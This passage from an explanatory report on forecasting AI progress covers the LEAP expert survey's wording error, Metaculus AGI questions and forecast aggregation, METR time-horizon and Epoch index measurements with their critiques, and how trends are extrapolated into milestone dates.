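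But LEAP asked for a share of the votes, not the probability of winning. Suppose the same forecaster expects 85% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% to choose it otherwise. The expected share is 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 35%. According to titotal, LEAP scores this question by squared error, which makes 35% the best answer. If LEAP scored by absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case.

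Few people would work this out while taking a survey. One superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question, and others probably did too. The 23% therefore probably mixes answers to different questions, and readers can't tell from it how likely the experts thought rapid progress was.

The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, a researcher there, defended the use of votes because they can be scored and they separate a stubborn panelist's own view from what the group will say. He also argued that the error has little effect on the report's main findings, and titotal agrees that it doesn't invalidate the rest of the report. But titotal recommends also asking panelists directly for their own probability. That would make the survey slightly longer, but it would show what the experts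 believe, which most readers want to know. The later AGI question avoids part of the problem because it asks for a probability and the institute reports the answer as the probability of a vote.

Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, also criticized the scenarios. Even in the slow one, some homes have robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher by the end of 2030, but Metaculus forecasters didn't expect a reliable household robot until 2032. Bouchard put the chance of the slow scenario's capabilities arriving on time at well below 0.1%, and suspected that calling the scenario "slow" led panelists to treat it as the least progress possible.

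One of the report's researchers replied that panelists had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covers a world with less progress than the scenario describes, and added that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. The label could still have influenced the answers, but the scenario now looks too modest in at least one respect. In it, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, but by late November 2026 AI had helped to solve many, including the Riemann hypothesis.

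### Metaculus's two AGI questions

Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, set the better-known of Metaculus's two questions about AGI. It replaces a vote with tests. A copy of the criteria in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* requires a single system that can:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, exchanging text, images and audio with judges who try to expose it
- assemble a detailed model car, or something equivalent, from written instructions when given suitable robotic hardware
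- average at least 90% on a large set of exam-style questions known as MMLU
- do well on APPS, a set of programming problems, where only a program that passes every check counts.

The Turing test and the model car task each require only one successful demonstration, though Metaculus staff decide whether the Turing test was well designed. These criteria depend less on opinion than LEAP's vote does. However, Longterm Wiki cautions that a system could meet all four and still be unable to replace human workers.

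The companion question, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, has easier requirements and doesn't ask the system to build anything. As *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* explains, the system must score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages. It must also explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge with less than 100 hours of play.

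On a Metaculus page from some time after mid-May 2026, the median for general AI was November 2030, and the middle half of the probability fell between March 2028 and October 2036. About 1,900 people had made forecasts. The median for weakly general AI was September 2027.

The date for general AI had moved a long way in both directions:

| Time of forecast | Median |
|---|---|
| Around early 2025 | April 2030 |
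| October 2025 | October 2033 |
| February 2026 | April 2033 |
| March 2026 | September 2032 |
| After mid-May 2026 | November 2030 |

The median forecast date for weakly general AI once moved even faster, from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year, according to The Decoder. The question was still open after January 2026 had passed.

Metaculus's date for general AI is about 20 years earlier than the LEAP experts' date, but the milestones differ. LEAP's AGI must do nearly all the work in every desk occupation, which is much harder than passing Metaculus's four tests, although it doesn't have to handle a model car. LEAP's median is also conditional on AGI arriving this century, unlike Metaculus's. In the early-2025 forecast, the Metaculus community put only 1.7% on a date after 2199, whereas LEAP's median expert puts 20% on the panel not agreeing before 2100 that AGI has arrived. The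 fairer comparison is therefore between 2030 for Metaculus and roughly 2057 for LEAP, which widens the gap to about 27 years.

### How platforms combine forecasts

LEAP usually reports the middle answer, so each panelist counts about equally apart from the adjustments for who responded. Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts. Its standard rule keeps each person's latest forecast, numbers them from oldest to newest, and gives forecast number *n* a weight proportional to

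*e*^√*n*.

For a question about a date, Metaculus then takes a weighted average of everyone's probability curves. With 1,900 forecasters, the 60 or so most recent forecasts would have half the total weight. This lets the published date respond quickly to news even though most people rarely update, but it also lets a small, active group move it. The swings in the table needn't mean that most of the 1,900 changed their minds.

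Forecasts can be combined by averaging their probabilities or by taking the geometric mean of their odds. Suppose one forecaster gives a milestone a 50% chance by 2040 and another gives it 90%. The average probability is 70%. In odds, the forecasts are 1 to 1 and 9 to 1. Their geometric mean is √(1 × 9) = 3, or 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75%. The gap between the two methods grows as the second forecaster becomes more certain. If the second forecaster says 99%, the average probability is 74.5%, but the odds method gives about 91%.

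How much influence the confident forecaster deserves depends on what the two people know. Two forecasters might start from even odds and each find independent evidence that raises their estimate to 80%, or 4 to 1. Someone who had seen both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds and reach 16 to 1, or 94%, but either kind of averaging would leave the group at 80%. Murphy and colleagues note that an average of well-calibrated forecasts need not be well calibrated itself, and this is one reason why.

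Some forecasters push a group's average further from 50%. This works badly if everyone relies on the same evidence, because it counts that evidence more than once. People who forecast AGI mostly read about the same models and test results, so there is little reason to make their combined forecast more confident.

### When the answer is decades away

A standing panel can learn from its mistakes on short-term questions. In late 2025, LEAP asked about the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, so panelists could quickly see that they had underestimated progress. If AGI is decades away, they won't be able to check their forecasts of it against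 an outcome for a long time. Until then, repeating the question mainly shows how opinion changes.

Prizes also motivate forecasters less when the payout is decades away. At an interest rate of 5%, a $100 prize paid in 2050 is worth about $31 in 2026. The experts LEAP invited were about 40 years old on average, so they would be about 115 in 2100. Few can expect to collect a prize for a correct forecast about the whole century or have to explain a wrong one. Metaculus's question for general AI stays open until December 2199 unless it resolves sooner.

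Long-term accountability also requires an organization that lasts. The institute has committed to running LEAP for at least three years, but a vote in 2050 would require someone to keep the panel running, replace members who leave and apply a definition of AGI that refers to how well professionals worked in 2025. New members might judge the same system differently, so today's panelists are forecasting the opinions of people who may not have joined yet.

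The Forecasting Research Institute's main approach is to find out who does best on short-term questions and then look at what those people expect in the long run. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes its earlier attempt to link short-term accuracy to long-run expectations, in a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. The approach is sensible, but it needs a variety of short-term questions. If AI advances faster than most forecasters expect for a few years, the people who expected the fastest progress will get the best scores, whether they understood AI better or were simply more optimistic. Their early dates for AGI would then look more credible than they should.

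## How is AI progress measured so that it can be extrapolated?

To extrapolate AI progress, forecasters need a measure that grows in some regular way across many years of AI systems, and they need to know roughly what level of it a milestone would require. Ordinary test scores don't grow regularly over that many years. METR and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, have each built a measure meant to do better.

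### Why test scores extrapolate badly

AI developers usually report results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Once the best models get nearly everything right, a benchmark can no longer measure progress, which researchers call saturation. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) observes that individual benchmarks are saturating more and more quickly, so each one covers only a short period of AI history.

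Scores mislead well before they reach the ceiling. Suppose an AI developer's models gain exactly two units of ability a year, and a model's chance of answering a question is

1 / (1 + *e*^−(ability − difficulty)).

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that passes through 50% where ability equals difficulty. The table gives the scores on an easy test, with all questions at difficulty 0, and a hard test, with all questions at difficulty 4.

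| Year | Ability | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 3 | 4 | 98% | 50% |
| 4 | 6 | 99.8% | 88% |

A forecaster who extended the easy test's first two scores in a straight line would predict 126% for year 3. The same method would predict 22% on the hard test, less than half the actual score. Progress would seem to be slowing on the easy test and speeding up on the hard one, even though the models improved at a constant pace.

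Some well-known benchmarks add to the problem because their designers kept only the questions that the best models of the day got wrong. Scores on such a test start near the bottom of the S-curve, and AI looks worse relative to people than it would on a neutral selection of questions.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks AI can complete, meaning how long they take people, rather than by a test score. Task length has no upper limit, and people can picture an hour's work more easily than a score of 62% on an exam.

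The first step is to collect tasks. The 2025 suite had 170, mostly in software. Sixty-six were single steps that took a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files probably contains a password. Another 97 took a person from about a minute to 30 hours, and the remaining seven were research engineering problems of about eight hours each. Looking up a fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and making a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster takes eight hours. A computer program scores every attempt.

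METR then times people with the relevant expertise as they attempt the tasks. For the 2025 paper, they made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), about four people typically try each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. For 29% of the tasks in a later version, too few people succeeded or the timings were unusable, so METR used an expert's estimate instead.

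Next, each AI system attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. If *p* is the system's chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes, the curve is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable system has a higher *α*, and *β* is how much the log odds drop each time the task length doubles. METR gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, because a system that solves one will often solve the others.

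A small invented example shows how the fit works. An AI system makes ten attempts at tasks of each of four lengths:

| Human time | Successes in 10 attempts | Fitted chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 9 | 91% |
| 8 minutes | 7 | 68% |
| 32 minutes | 3 | 32% |
| 128 minutes | 1 | 9% |

A computer search finds that *α* ≈ 3.03 and *β* ≈ 0.757 make these results most probable. Each doubling in task length therefore roughly halves the odds of success. At a 50% chance of success, the odds are 1 to 1 and their logarithm is zero, so log₂ *t* = 3.03 / 0.757 ≈ 4, and the 50% time horizon is 2⁴, or 16 minutes. At 80%, the odds are 4 to 1 and their logarithm is 1.39, so log₂ *t* = (3.03 − 1.39) / 0.757 ≈ 2.17, and the horizon is about 4.5 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a somewhat larger gap for real systems, whose 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as their 50% horizons.

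AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the paper's coauthors, starts from the statement that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. This means that the model succeeds at about half of the tasks in METR's suite that take a human about five hours. The figure is easy to misread as the time the model spends working, which METR ignores, or as a claim that the model can do any five-hour task.

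METR plots each system's time horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date, so a straight line means a constant doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, so the method doesn't force the points into a line.

### From 50 minutes to a work week

Kwa and colleagues applied the method to 13 leading models released from 2019 to 2025. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months. When they left out very short tasks, the growth rate from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the longer trend. They also saw signs of faster growth in 2024, which METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) describes as a possible doubling every four months. News reports sometimes give the four-month figure as the original finding.

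By the end of 2025, the suite was running short of hard tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1, with 228 tasks, including 31 of eight hours or longer, up from 14. The additions narrowed the error ranges for recent models. The new estimates also showed faster growth. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, estimated from them a tenfold increase per year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with 3.3-fold per year at the old seven-month doubling time.

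Even with the extra tasks, METR soon had too few hard ones to measure a new model precisely. The following month, it estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of about one hour. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a member of METR's staff, reports that of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least once and four reliably. Because there were so few tasks that the model always failed, METR had little evidence about the task length at which the model's success rate fell to 50%.

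The gap between Opus 4.6's two horizons shows how imprecise such an estimate is. Its success rate fell so slowly as tasks got longer that its 80% horizon was about one fourteenth of its 50% horizon, which implies a *β* of about 0.37. On a curve that shallow, succeeding on 60% of the 14.5-hour tasks instead of 50% would more than double the 50% horizon. A few lucky or unlucky runs can therefore change the 50% horizon a lot.

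On November 20, 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of the tasks models can complete has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

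| Publication | Tasks | A leading model's 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 170 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 50 minutes | 7 months |
| Version 1.1, January 2026 | 228 | Claude Opus 4.6, 14.5 hours | About 3.6 months for recent models |
| November 2026 | Much longer tasks added | GPT-6 Astra, about a work week | About 3.6 months |

An increase from 50 minutes to a 40-hour week is 48-fold, or between five and six doublings. At the original pace, this would have taken more than three years, but the first and latest publications are only 20 months apart. However, "about a work week" is a loose figure. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, not measurements.

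### Tasks that need judgment

The new suite also includes work that a computer can't score. In one task, AI models had to design AI evaluations for METR's researchers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

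Models are also improving at work that is hard to check, such as designing evaluations. METR rated the evaluations designed by newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier the models had been "clearly below the bar". But there are few such tasks, and a doubling time can't be calculated from verbal grades. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish.

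That is a serious gap for a forecaster, because the milestones people care about most involve judgment. Tasks that a computer can score quickly suit reinforcement learning and are also the easiest to put in a benchmark. The time horizon may therefore grow fastest on the kind of work that METR can measure best.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* handles benchmark saturation differently, by combining many benchmarks into a single number. This puts models from different years on one scale, even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

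The method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for comparing students who sat different exams. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a related index for mathematics gives a model of ability *θ* this chance of answering a question correctly:

1 / (1 + *e*^−*a*(*θ* − *b*)).

Here *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is its discrimination, which is how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. A computer estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

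The easy and hard tests in the first table show why this works. Suppose the year 1 model took only the easy test, the year 4 model took only the hard one, and the year 2 model took both. The year 2 model's scores of 88% and 12% show that the hard test is four units harder. We can then calculate that the year 4 model is six units more capable than the year 1 model. When a benchmark saturates, Epoch can add a harder one and keep the same scale, as long as some models have taken both.

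The units of Epoch's indices are arbitrary. Epoch scaled its mathematics index to match the main one by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports main-index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A reader can't tell from these scores what a model at 166 can do that one at 162 can't, whereas a time horizon of one hour at least describes a kind of task. Nguyen and Fithian see this as a drawback Epoch accepts in order to include so many benchmarks.

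A single overall score also hides uneven abilities. GPT-6 Astra leads overall because it scores 170 on the mathematics benchmarks, but it scores 164 on the software engineering benchmarks, behind Fable 5.1's 167. For a forecaster interested in the Automated Coder, the software score is probably more useful than the overall score.

### Has progress sped up?

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI had been improving faster than before. It used four measures: the Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the mathematics index and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems.

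Almost any curve with enough bends will fit past data, so Epoch judged curves by how well they predicted data left out of the fit. It took the models released up to a certain date, fitted eight kinds of curve to them and checked each curve's predictions, mainly for the following six months. Then it added the next release and repeated the process. The eight curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date.

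On three of the four measures, progress had clearly sped up. The best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer and became common after 2024. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. METR also estimates that progress on Anthropic's own index has sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025, although it is unsure of the cause (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026).

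The WeirdML index showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code for each WeirdML problem and can't use outside tools, and developers haven't concentrated on this setting in training. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch warns that the speed-up may not extend to other work.

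The test supports the claim that progress has accelerated more strongly than it supports any particular rate, because on each measure several accelerating curves did about as well as the pair of lines. Extending a steadily steepening curve will give nearly the same forecast as extending the lines for the next six months, but the forecasts may be very different over the next five years.

### Does ten times the time mean ten times the difficulty?

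METR's curve assumes that each doubling in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible one whose shape they estimated from the data.

In this analysis, tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely more difficult for AI than tasks that take them about 2 minutes. Outside that range, the relationship between task length and difficulty was close to a straight line. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

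Suppose the first increase requires one unit of ability and the second requires three. If a developer's models gain one unit every four months, the first increase would take four months and the second would take a year. The horizon would seem to grow more slowly even though the models were improving at the same rate.

The flexible model predicted the results of held-out tasks better than a standard curve did on all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures. The correction matters most for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as GPT-4o. It doesn't overturn the exponential trend, which they explicitly say they do not challenge. When they plotted their estimate of each system's underlying ability, without converting it to minutes, the chart looked almost identical to METR's. METR's line may therefore track ability fairly well, even where its labels in minutes are wrong.

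Leading models had left the flat stretch by early 2025, so it can't explain their recent gains. But Nguyen and Fithian's data stop at tasks of about 30 hours, and they see no reason to expect longer tasks to follow the same line. The newest horizon, about a work week, is already beyond their data. If tasks between one week and one month are about equally hard for AI, a small improvement could quadruple the horizon. If difficulty rises steeply with length, the horizon could grow slowly for years.

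### Whose hours count?

The measured human times are also uncertain, because people differ in speed. ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. If METR's timed experts were systematically faster or slower than typical experts by as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would shift up or down by a factor of 2.3. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

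METR also leaves out people's failed attempts when it averages how long a task takes. People who give up would mostly have needed longer than those who finished, so the average is too short. When ErnestScribbler accounted for the failures, the horizons rose by 28–47%.

The doubling time is much more reliable. It changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor doesn't affect how quickly they double. If horizons measured as 1, 2 and 4 hours were really 2.3, 4.6 and 9.2 hours, each would still be twice the one before.

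An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend line. For example, METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger experts, a possibility that ErnestScribbler raises and the published data can't rule out. The long tasks would then take a typical expert longer than METR's figures show, so the estimates of recent horizons would be too low and the true doubling time would be shorter than estimated.

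How long a task takes depends on who does it, even among qualified people. Kwa and colleagues compared outside contractors with regular maintainers on a small set of real fixes to METR's own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, since they had to learn the code first. When METR used the contractors' times, the AI performed about as its horizon predicted. An employer who compares AI with staff who already know the code should therefore expect a much shorter horizon than the published one.

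### Are the tasks too tidy?

Most of METR's tasks come with clear instructions, need little background knowledge and have a result that a program can score, which is rarely true of office work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that many people who share METR's chart imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. The chart covers software tasks, so supporting that claim would require evidence about other kinds of work.

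Kwa and colleagues anticipated part of the objection by rating their longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as whether the surroundings change during the task. AI did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but its performance improved at a similar rate on both. If that pattern holds generally, the published horizon is too long for messy work, but the doubling time is still about right.

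The method works less well for other kinds of work. METR found similar time horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen. A time horizon also means little when longer tasks aren't harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian note that the time humans took to answer questions about videos hardly predicted whether AI would succeed, and a later study by Mertens and colleagues found the same weakness across a wide range of economically relevant tasks.

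Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, criticizes METR's trend using OpenAI's and Google's own records of how often models succeed on tasks their employees give them. Faisal puts the resulting 80% horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes for Google. Using the same models' scores on Epoch's index, Naam estimated that METR's trend would imply horizons 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

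Part of this gap may come from the comparison itself. METR did not test these models directly for the comparison, so the larger figures depend on a conversion from one scale to the other. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the employees' tasks may be impossible, whereas METR made sure that a person had completed every task in its original suite. This matters at an 80% threshold. If a quarter of employees' requests were impossible, even a perfect AI would succeed only 75% of the time and would have no 80% horizon.

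However, impossible requests probably don't explain the whole gap. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original suite. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes a similar result from Epoch AI's own office, where none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

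Whether the gap is growing matters more for extrapolation than its size. A constant factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would delay a milestone by 18 months at the recent pace. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolated horizons did. Kwa and colleagues saw no such divergence between messy and tidy tasks, but their data end in early 2025, and developers have since trained models heavily on checkable tasks. Four months of data from one company aren't enough to establish that the gap is growing. If it keeps widening, the 3.6-month doubling time will be a poor guide to when AI can do ordinary jobs.

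### The cost of longer tasks

METR could answer some of these criticisms with more and better measurements, but timing people gets more expensive as AI improves. METR acknowledged in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that most of the tasks behind its original estimates took contractors eight hours or less and that it needed much longer tasks.

Having four people attempt each of a hundred 40-hour tasks would take 16,000 hours, more than six times the total for all the timed attempts in the 2025 paper. Some attempts would fail and give no usable completion time, since only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks in that paper succeeded. If the time horizon grows tenfold in another year, METR will need tasks that take a person ten weeks of full-time work, and at that rate the horizon would grow by more than half while the person completed one.

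An alternative is to estimate how long tasks take people instead of measuring it, as METR now does for most of its new tasks. Experts can probably estimate the length of a week-long project to within a factor of about two, but their errors could do more harm than the ones ErnestScribbler tested, because METR measured most of the short tasks and estimated most of the long ones. If the estimates are double the true times, the newest horizons are also doubled but the older ones are not, so recent growth looks faster than it was.

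### Can any scale have equal units?

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection to both METR's chart and Epoch's index, arguing that no measure of AI capability has equal units. One degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale, but nobody has shown that going from a one-hour horizon to two hours adds as much capability as going from 20 hours to 40, or that ten points on Epoch's index represent the same gain at 130 as at 160.

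Lewis accepts that scores can put models roughly in order. But claims that AI is improving exponentially, or hitting a wall, are about how much models improve, and score gains may not measure that. A model that goes from never making scientific breakthroughs to making one in every hundred attempts may change the world while gaining a single point. Another model may gain 20 points on an exam without becoming noticeably more useful.

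Lewis is right about claims of that kind, including many claims that progress has sped up. If four successive models have horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, the horizon grows by more hours each time, but always by one doubling. On a fixed set of tasks that take up to eight hours, the share the models complete would rise more and more slowly near the end. Progress across the same four models can therefore appear to be accelerating, steady or slowing, depending on the scale.

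To estimate when the horizon will reach 160 hours, a forecaster has to assume that the trend will continue, but not that each hour is an equal step in capability. The choice of scale still affects the estimate, because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on another. After horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, adding another 4 hours gives 12, while doubling again gives 16. The main reason to extrapolate by doubling is that the horizon has doubled fairly regularly since 2019, though future models may not follow that pattern.

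## How does a trend become a probability for a future milestone?

To get a date from METR's trend, a forecaster has to decide how long the best AI system's time horizon is today, how fast it will keep growing, and what horizon the milestone requires. If the doubling time stays constant,

time to milestone = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / current horizon).

Suppose the current horizon is a 40-hour work week and the milestone requires a work year of 2,000 hours. The horizon then has to grow 50-fold, which is about 5.6 doublings. Counting from November 2026, the formula gives these dates:

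| Required horizon | Doublings | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours (1 work year) | 5.6 | 20 months, July 2028 | 40 months, March 2030 |
| 20,000 hours (10 work years) | 9.0 | 32 months, July 2029 | 63 months, February 2032 |

Using METR's original doubling time of seven months instead of the recent 3.6 months almost doubles the projected time to the milestone. Raising the required horizon tenfold adds 3.3 doublings, which take one year at the faster pace and nearly two at the slower. If the current horizon estimate of 40 hours is off by a factor of 2.3, as ErnestScribbler's analysis allows, the date moves by only four to eight months.

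The forecaster must also choose a success rate. The 40-hour figure is a 50% horizon, and 80% horizons in METR's first paper were about a fifth as long. A forecast for a milestone that requires 80% success on year-long tasks would therefore start from about 8 hours, which adds more than two doublings and lengthens the estimate from 20 months to 29.

To judge how far a trend can be extrapolated, the AI Futures Project uses the rule of thumb that it will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. METR's data begin in 2019, so the rule would allow extrapolation to about 2034. But the faster pace began only in 2024, so the rule would allow extrapolating that pace only to about 2029.

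### From one date to a curve

A forecaster who is unsure of the inputs can try several values of each. The next table shows the months until the milestone for each combination of three doubling times and three required horizons.

| Required horizon | 3.6 months | 5 months | 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours | 20 | 28 | 40 |
| 20,000 hours | 32 | 45 | 63 |
| 200,000 hours | 44 | 61 | 86 |

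If all nine combinations are equally likely, the probability that the milestone arrives within two years is 11% (one case in nine). It rises to 33% within three years (three cases), 67% within four (six cases) and 89% within six (eight cases). These percentages are points on a cumulative probability curve. The median is the fifth-shortest wait, 44 months, or July 2030.

A Monte Carlo simulation does the same with thousands of combinations, which a computer draws at random from continuous ranges. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, uses this method to forecast when AI will automate AI research and development (R&D). For each of the model's eight inputs, Kwa chose a lowest, a highest and a most likely value, and described these choices as "basically educated guesses". A 67% chance within four years therefore means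 that two thirds of the combinations drawn from the forecaster's guessed ranges lead to a date that early.

The result also depends on which input values go together, even if the range for each input stays the same. Suppose the forecaster believes that fast doubling always goes with a high required horizon, and slow doubling with a low one. Only three combinations remain, with waits of 44, 45 and 40 months, and the forecaster seems almost certain of a date in 2030. If fast doubling goes with a low required horizon instead, and slow doubling with a high one, the waits are 20, 45 and 86 months.

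In the nine-case example, the curve reaches 100% after 86 months because the trend continues in every combination. If there is a 20% chance that the trend stalls before the milestone, the probability of reaching it within four years falls from 67% to 53%.

### Do the doublings have to get faster?

So far each doubling has taken as long as the one before, which makes the growth exponential. Growth is superexponential if each doubling takes less time than the last. Starting from 40 hours and a first doubling of 3.6 months, the assumption changes the waits (in months) as follows:

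| Required horizon | Each doubling 10% shorter | All doublings equal | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours | 16 | 20 | 26 |
| 20,000 hours | 22 | 32 | 49 |
| 200,000 hours | 26 | 44 | 80 |
| Infinite | 36 | Never | Never |

If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 3.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 36 months. The required horizon then hardly matters, because the trend reaches an infinite horizon only 20 months after it reaches a horizon of one work year.

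The AI Futures Project argues that an AI's horizon could become infinite. On a natural reading, the horizon is the task length beyond which an employer would do better to hire a person. If AI eventually beats people at tasks of every length, no such length exists, so the horizon must become infinite at some definite date, which cannot happen on an exponential trend.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's creators, illustrates this with a toy model in which people and AI both do better the longer they work on a task. Suppose an AI starts 10 points ahead of a person, and the person gains 1 point an hour. If the AI gains 0.8 points an hour, the person catches up after 10 / (1 − 0.8) = 50 hours. If the AI gains 0.9, the person needs 100 hours, and if it gains 1, the person never catches up. Two equal increases in the AI's hourly gain therefore raise its horizon, the time the person takes to catch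 up, from 50 hours to 100 and then to infinity.

A physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog replied that a finite horizon is enough. An engineer who spends a quarter of a 40-year career on software does ten years of software work, so an AI that reliably completes ten-year tasks exceeds any single person. Chess programs are far better than grandmasters, yet nobody would say they can solve infinitely long puzzles. The commenter also considers an exponential the safer default because it assumes the least about the future. Both people and machines, the commenter adds, eventually stop improving their work however long they spend on it.

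Kokotajlo answered that the toy model gives the same qualitative result when the lines bend, but accepted that an exponential with a lower required horizon is a reasonable alternative. The two positions can give nearly the same date. In the table above, exponential growth reaches a horizon of one work year in 20 months, and growth with shrinking doublings reaches ten work years in 22. Problems arise when a forecaster combines an exponential with a requirement chosen for shrinking doublings. When Kokotajlo switched to an exponential and kept everything else fixed, his date for the Automated Coder (AC), the point when a company would rather lose its software engineers than its coding AI, moved five years later, to 2034. With a recent doubling time of about four months, the exponential gave 2030. Kwa found an even larger effect in METR's research note, where changing how quickly the doublings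 shrink could move the AC from 2028 to 2049.

Recent data do not settle whether the trend is exponential or superexponential. The horizon has doubled faster since 2024, as a superexponential trend would predict, but in December 2025 Kokotajlo leaned towards a different explanation, that companies had begun to spend much more on reinforcement learning and could not keep increasing that spending at the same rate. *METR Time Horizons* also forecast a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. In November 2026 METR's doubling time was still about 3.6 months, so the slowdown had not come. A steady doubling time fits an exponential trend better than a superexponential one, but the newest horizon estimates are also the least certain.

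### The AI Futures Model

Neither shape allows for changes in what drives the trend. Companies may run short of chips, money or electricity, which would slow it, or AI may take over part of the research, which would speed it up. The AI Futures Project's model, published in December 2025, includes both.

The model tracks effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by software efficiency, so a tenfold increase in each raises it a hundredfold. As effective compute rises, AI can do a growing share of a company's coding, and the AC arrives at the level where AI can do all of it. The original version used METR's time horizon only to estimate that level.

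Faster coding lets the company run experiments faster, but every experiment also needs computing power. Once all the chips are in use, more coding labor helps less and less. The company can still improve its choice of experiments, which depends on research taste, the project's term for the ability to pick promising directions, select experiments and learn from the results. In the model, an AI that matches the best human researcher at this and can also do all the coding is a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).

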